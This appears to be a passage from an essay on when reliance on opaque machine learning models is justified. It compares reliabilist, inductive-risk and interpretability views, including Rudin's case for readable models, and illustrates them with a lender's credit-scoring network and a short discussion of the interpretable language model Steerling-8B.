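Durán, who calls his version of the theory computational reliabilism, thinks a high score alone justifies very little. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It reached an AUROC of 0.954. (Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, but an AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, the network's accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that with the real labels it had found some pattern in the photographs.

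Even so, nobody would be justified in believing that a stranger is a criminal because this network says so. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and courts, and the network's two categories have no connection with what researchers know about crime. Durán therefore looks for three types of evidence, which he calls reliability indicators:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, careful handling of data, and design choices that have worked in earlier systems.
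- Scientific practice covers the part that experts played in building the model and how well its concepts fit established knowledge.
- The social construction of reliability includes attempts by other researchers to repeat, dispute and correct the results.

Wu and Zhang's network does well on technical performance and badly on scientific practice. BenevolentAI's system did well on both when it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. But only the debate that followed brought out the concern that the drug could leave some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, vulnerable to other viruses. A system may also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

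The lender could collect all three types of evidence without understanding its network. It has the clean test, its credit specialists can examine the inputs and the definition of default, and an outside team can repeat the work. This makes Durán's position much stronger than an appeal to 3,000 successes. It also requires somebody to understand lending and the data very well.

Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. Experts can vouch for a model only if their field has settled standards for using models, and new models tend to upset those standards. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give a risk score. Durán also admits he has no general way to weigh conflicting indicators. If the model passes the lender's test but a specialist is suspicious of an input, such as the hour of submission, the theory doesn't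 determine whether to use the model.

### Why a record alone may not be enough

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but denies that past success justifies them. The overall record of deep learning cannot justify reliance, because nobody can count the failed models that researchers never published. Even with a complete count, scientists would learn little about any particular model.

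A single model's own record is better evidence, but Duede gives two reasons it is still not enough. Training can produce many models that score alike on tests but behave differently in use, as the fifty image classifiers did. In many fields, extreme events are also much more common than people would expect from a bell curve, so a test may miss the ones that matter most.

Suppose the lender also makes business loans, and one in 100,000 of them loses €10 million. These losses add €100 to the average cost of a loan. A test on 3,000 loans has a 97% chance of including no such loss, so its estimate of the average cost would probably be far too low.

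Duede's conclusion seems right for costs like these and for new populations, but it is too strong for simple error rates. The $3/n$ bound on how often the model wrongly rejects people from the tested population holds however strange the rare cases are, so the test record is enough if the lender only wants to bound that rate.

Duede also considers whether we could trust a model as we trust an instrument or an expert. People rely on a mercury thermometer because heat makes mercury expand in a regular way, and on a simulation because it follows a procedure that theory supports. Duede finds no equivalent for a deep network and concludes that relying on one requires a new kind of justification. Grote and colleagues point out that Duede doesn't say what that justification would be, apart from better tools for interpreting models.

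### Carrying a result to another place or year

A test result applies next year only if conditions then are sufficiently like those in the test. Spelda and Stritecky stress in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that people, not the model, predict this similarity, and they ask what justifies the prediction.

Past experience alone can't tell a lender how likely a credit model is to keep working. Suppose that in eight of the last ten years, applicants were similar enough to those of the year before for credit models to keep working. The lender might infer an 80% chance that this will happen again, but that inference is justified only if the coming year belongs with the previous ten, which is what is in doubt. Statistical theory doesn't remove the doubt, because its results depend on all the cases coming from one distribution, or from several that have something stable in common.

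Spelda and Stritecky think that this circle can't be broken, so they give up on justifying reliability and aim for optimality instead. They use a method from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Applied to the lender, it would combine the forecasts of several methods, such as the network, a simple formula and the loan officers, and give more weight to those that have done well:

$$\text{forecast} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\eta s_i}.$$

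Here $p_i$ is the forecast of method $i$, $s_i$ is its total success so far, and $\eta$ determines how quickly weight moves to the successful methods. After $n$ rounds with $m$ methods, the success rate of the combination is below that of the best single method by at most

$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

For a suitable measure of success, this holds however the world changes. With four methods, the combination falls short of the best one by at most 21 percentage points after 100 rounds and about two points after 10,000. If the lender updates the weights once a quarter, 100 rounds take 25 years. Updating the weights also requires knowing who would have repaid, including among the people the lender rejected. And if all four methods fail in a recession, the combination fails too, so this result can justify choosing the best available method but not trusting any of them.

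Simple formulas can stop working too, as the published decision tree would in a recession. But a loan officer who can see that the formula depends heavily on rent can ask whether rents are about to change, and nobody can easily make that check with the network.

### How the stakes change the demand for evidence

The amount of evidence people need also depends on what happens if they are wrong. Suppose the model saves the lender €10 per application, and a wrongful rejection costs an applicant €1,000. The savings outweigh the harm if the error rate is below 1%, and about 300 test cases without an error are enough to support that figure. If a wrongful rejection means losing a home, at a cost of €100,000, the rate has to be below 0.01%, and the lender needs about 30,000 such cases.

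In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that higher stakes call for other kinds of evidence as well. Sullivan compares two image classifiers built in roughly the same way. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, and the other is supposed to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They are about equally opaque, but doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer. (The melanoma model was accurate only on white skin, so that evidence doesn't justify using it on everyone.) The link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan therefore thinks that researchers need much more independent evidence before they accept what the second model seems to show.

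According to Sullivan, higher stakes also increase the need for transparency. If researchers conclude from a model that a certain visual pattern makes the difference between a mole and a melanoma, they have to check that the model depends on that pattern. A reliabilist could fairly reply that this matters only to people who use a model to explain something, so a lender that used only the scores could ignore it. But a lender that tells rejected applicants what to change is making claims about how its model works, and the model's test record doesn't support those claims.

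### What supports a drug besides the trial

A drug with an unknown mechanism has several kinds of support, and the lender's model has only some of them:

| Support | A drug with an unknown mechanism | The lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Trials compare similar patients with and without the drug | The test shows who repaid, but not whether loan officers would have decided better |
| Stability | The molecule stays the same, and human biology changes slowly | The lender may retrain the model, the economy changes, and applicants adapt |
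| Limits of use | Researchers vary the dose and identify patients who should not take the drug | Nobody has mapped where the model starts to fail |
| Follow-up | Doctors can report harm in any patient who takes the drug | The lender sees repayment only from people it approved |

Stability is probably the most important difference between aspirin and a credit model. A ten-year-old trial of aspirin is still good evidence because neither aspirin nor the human body has changed much. Antibiotics are more like a credit model, since bacteria evolve resistance and a drug that passed its trials can stop working.

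The lender can provide some of the missing support. It could assign applications at random to the model or to loan officers and compare the results, and it could keep approving a small random share of the people it would normally reject. Hospitals have run trials of this kind. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one in which 80,033 women had their breast scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of detected cancer, and the AI system greatly reduced staff workload. Grote and colleagues warn that trials of models raise methodological problems that drug trials don't. For example, the result depends on how people respond to the model's advice, which may change as they get used to it.

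Ratti and Zuchowski don't think the comparison proves that trials will work as well for models as for drugs. Drug trials succeed despite doctors' ignorance of mechanisms, so AI developers can't expect equal success just because they are equally ignorant. Ratti and Zuchowski use the comparison to work out what developers should record. Researchers who test a drug learn the dose, the timing and the type of patient for which it works, and a doctor needs that information to judge whether it will help someone new. For a model, the equivalent includes the intended users, the source and quality of the data, the hardware, the measures of performance and the decision the model is meant to support. A model that is reliable under the tested conditions may not be reliable in a new setting, and such a record lets a new user compare the two settings.

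### Rudin's case for replacing opaque models

In Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite course. Rudin argues that developers should build models that people can read, and that an explanation of an opaque model is a poor substitute. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. If it doesn't, it is wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. (This applies to explanations of a whole model, not to a counterfactual that the lender has actually run.)

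Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 items of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS and the three-rule model were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

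Models with fewer inputs also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter 130 items by hand, with a 1% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

To find short models, Rudin's method penalises length. It looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f.$$

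Suppose a list of three rules gets 20% of cases wrong and a list of ten gets 15% wrong. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ per rule, the totals are 0.23 and 0.25, so the method chooses the short list. With $\lambda = 0.005$, they are 0.215 and 0.20, so it chooses the long one. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

COMPAS's failure to beat three rules is weak evidence against large neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that it is not a machine learning model and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it.

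When Rudin and colleagues tried to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from a fixed set of records, the algorithms they used differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. A reliabilist who compares finished models on a fixed test would miss that benefit.

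### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must always be less accurate, particularly for data such as credit records, whose inputs have clear meanings. The evidence from lending is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods in 2015 and found consistent gains of three to five AUROC points for ensembles, which combine many models. With a gain of that size, a model correctly ranks a defaulter as riskier than a repayer in three to five more of every 100 such pairs.

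In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best on average were TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, large networks already trained on many other tables, most of them synthetic. Their lead was greatest when there were few loans to learn from or very few defaults. But in their review of earlier research, Baesens and colleagues say that new readable methods often lose little accuracy.

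The loss can vary widely from one dataset to another. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, with XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the formula scored 0.70 and XGBoost 0.72 on one dataset, but on another the formula scored 0.48 and XGBoost 0.94. A neural network that the researchers designed to be interpretable scored 0.70 on the first dataset and 0.88 on the second. A lender can't tell from published averages how much it would lose, so it has to try both kinds of model on its own data.

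*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that even lists of rules and decision trees, which are readable when small, become harder to follow as they grow. A tree with 5,000 endpoints may be little easier to use than a neural network. A model that people can read may still puzzle them. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that interactions between inputs can produce patterns that defy financial intuition, although the lender could at least see such a pattern and investigate it.

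### A language model built to be interpretable

Rudin's proposal is much harder to apply to language models, because three rules aren't enough to write an email. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do so by the company Guide Labs. The team includes Julius Adebayo, whose experiments showed that several kinds of heat map are misleading. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters.

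The researchers built software that labelled more than a trillion pieces of text with over 33,000 concepts. They then trained the model to pass its internal results through a layer of concepts just before it chooses its words. Some of these concepts have labels, and an unlabelled part of the layer carries information the labels don't cover. The model's score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer. A user can therefore see how much a concept contributed to an output, and can strengthen or suppress that concept without retraining.

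Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used two to 16 times as much computing power. The other models also had more training, so the gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone. To isolate the effect of interpretability, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing power. The layer lowered performance slightly at all scales, and the larger models matched the human labels better.

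These results count against the idea that interpretability must involve bigger trade-offs as language models grow, though Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading models. The model is much less transparent than a list of three rules. The final sum is exact, but an ordinary network with billions of weights still determines how active each concept is. Nobody can read those weights and work out which concepts a new prompt will activate, so Steerling-8B remains opaque in the sense that matters for unseen cases. Its advantage is that its explanations are part of the calculation, and users can test them by changing the concepts.

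### Krishnan's doubts about interpretability

In the 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Krishnan questions whether interpretability is the right goal. According to Grote and colleagues, Krishnan holds that a model's reliability can justify using it, even if people can't see how it works inside. Krishnan makes exceptions for public trust, because many people think they need to know a model's logic to trust it, and for scientific discovery, where that logic may suggest new hypotheses.

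Grote and colleagues doubt the second exception. If a model leads a chemist to a promising molecule, the chemist still has to test the molecule, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone understood the model correctly. The exception for public trust raises a different problem, because an explanation can make people trust a model they shouldn't.

Krishnan's view is most convincing when people can check a model's outputs soon afterwards. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. The lender never learns whether most of the people it rejects would have repaid, so it may rely on a faulty model for years without noticing. Reading the model is one of the few ways to discover a rule such as "reject all newcomers" before it harms anyone.

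### What each side would accept from the lender

A reliabilist such as Durán could accept the network for applicants like those in the trial months, provided that credit specialists had examined its inputs and an outside team had repeated the test. The lender would also have to keep approving some applicants at random, and stop relying on the old result if a recession began. Spelda and Stritecky could accept the network as long as it outperformed the alternatives, but they wouldn't call it reliable for next year. Sullivan would ask for a check that the reasons in the lender's rejection letters are faithful to how the network decided, and for more evidence if the lender moved from small loans to mortgages.

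Rudin would want the lender to build an interpretable model first. She has proposed a rule that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and mentions credit scoring as a possible case. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Suppose the lender builds a scorecard with 15 inputs and tests it on the 3,000 trial applications. The network rejected 400 people, all of whom had defaulted. If the scorecard rejects the same 400 and nobody else, it has the same record as the network, and people can also read it. Rudin's rule would then require the lender to use the scorecard, and a reliabilist would have no reason to object.

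If the scorecard rejects only 300 of them, the lender would make 100 more bad loans with it than with the network. A reliabilist would then probably prefer the network, and even Rudin's stricter rule would allow it. But Rudin would expect the lender to use what it learned from the scorecard to improve its data and try again before deciding it needs the network.
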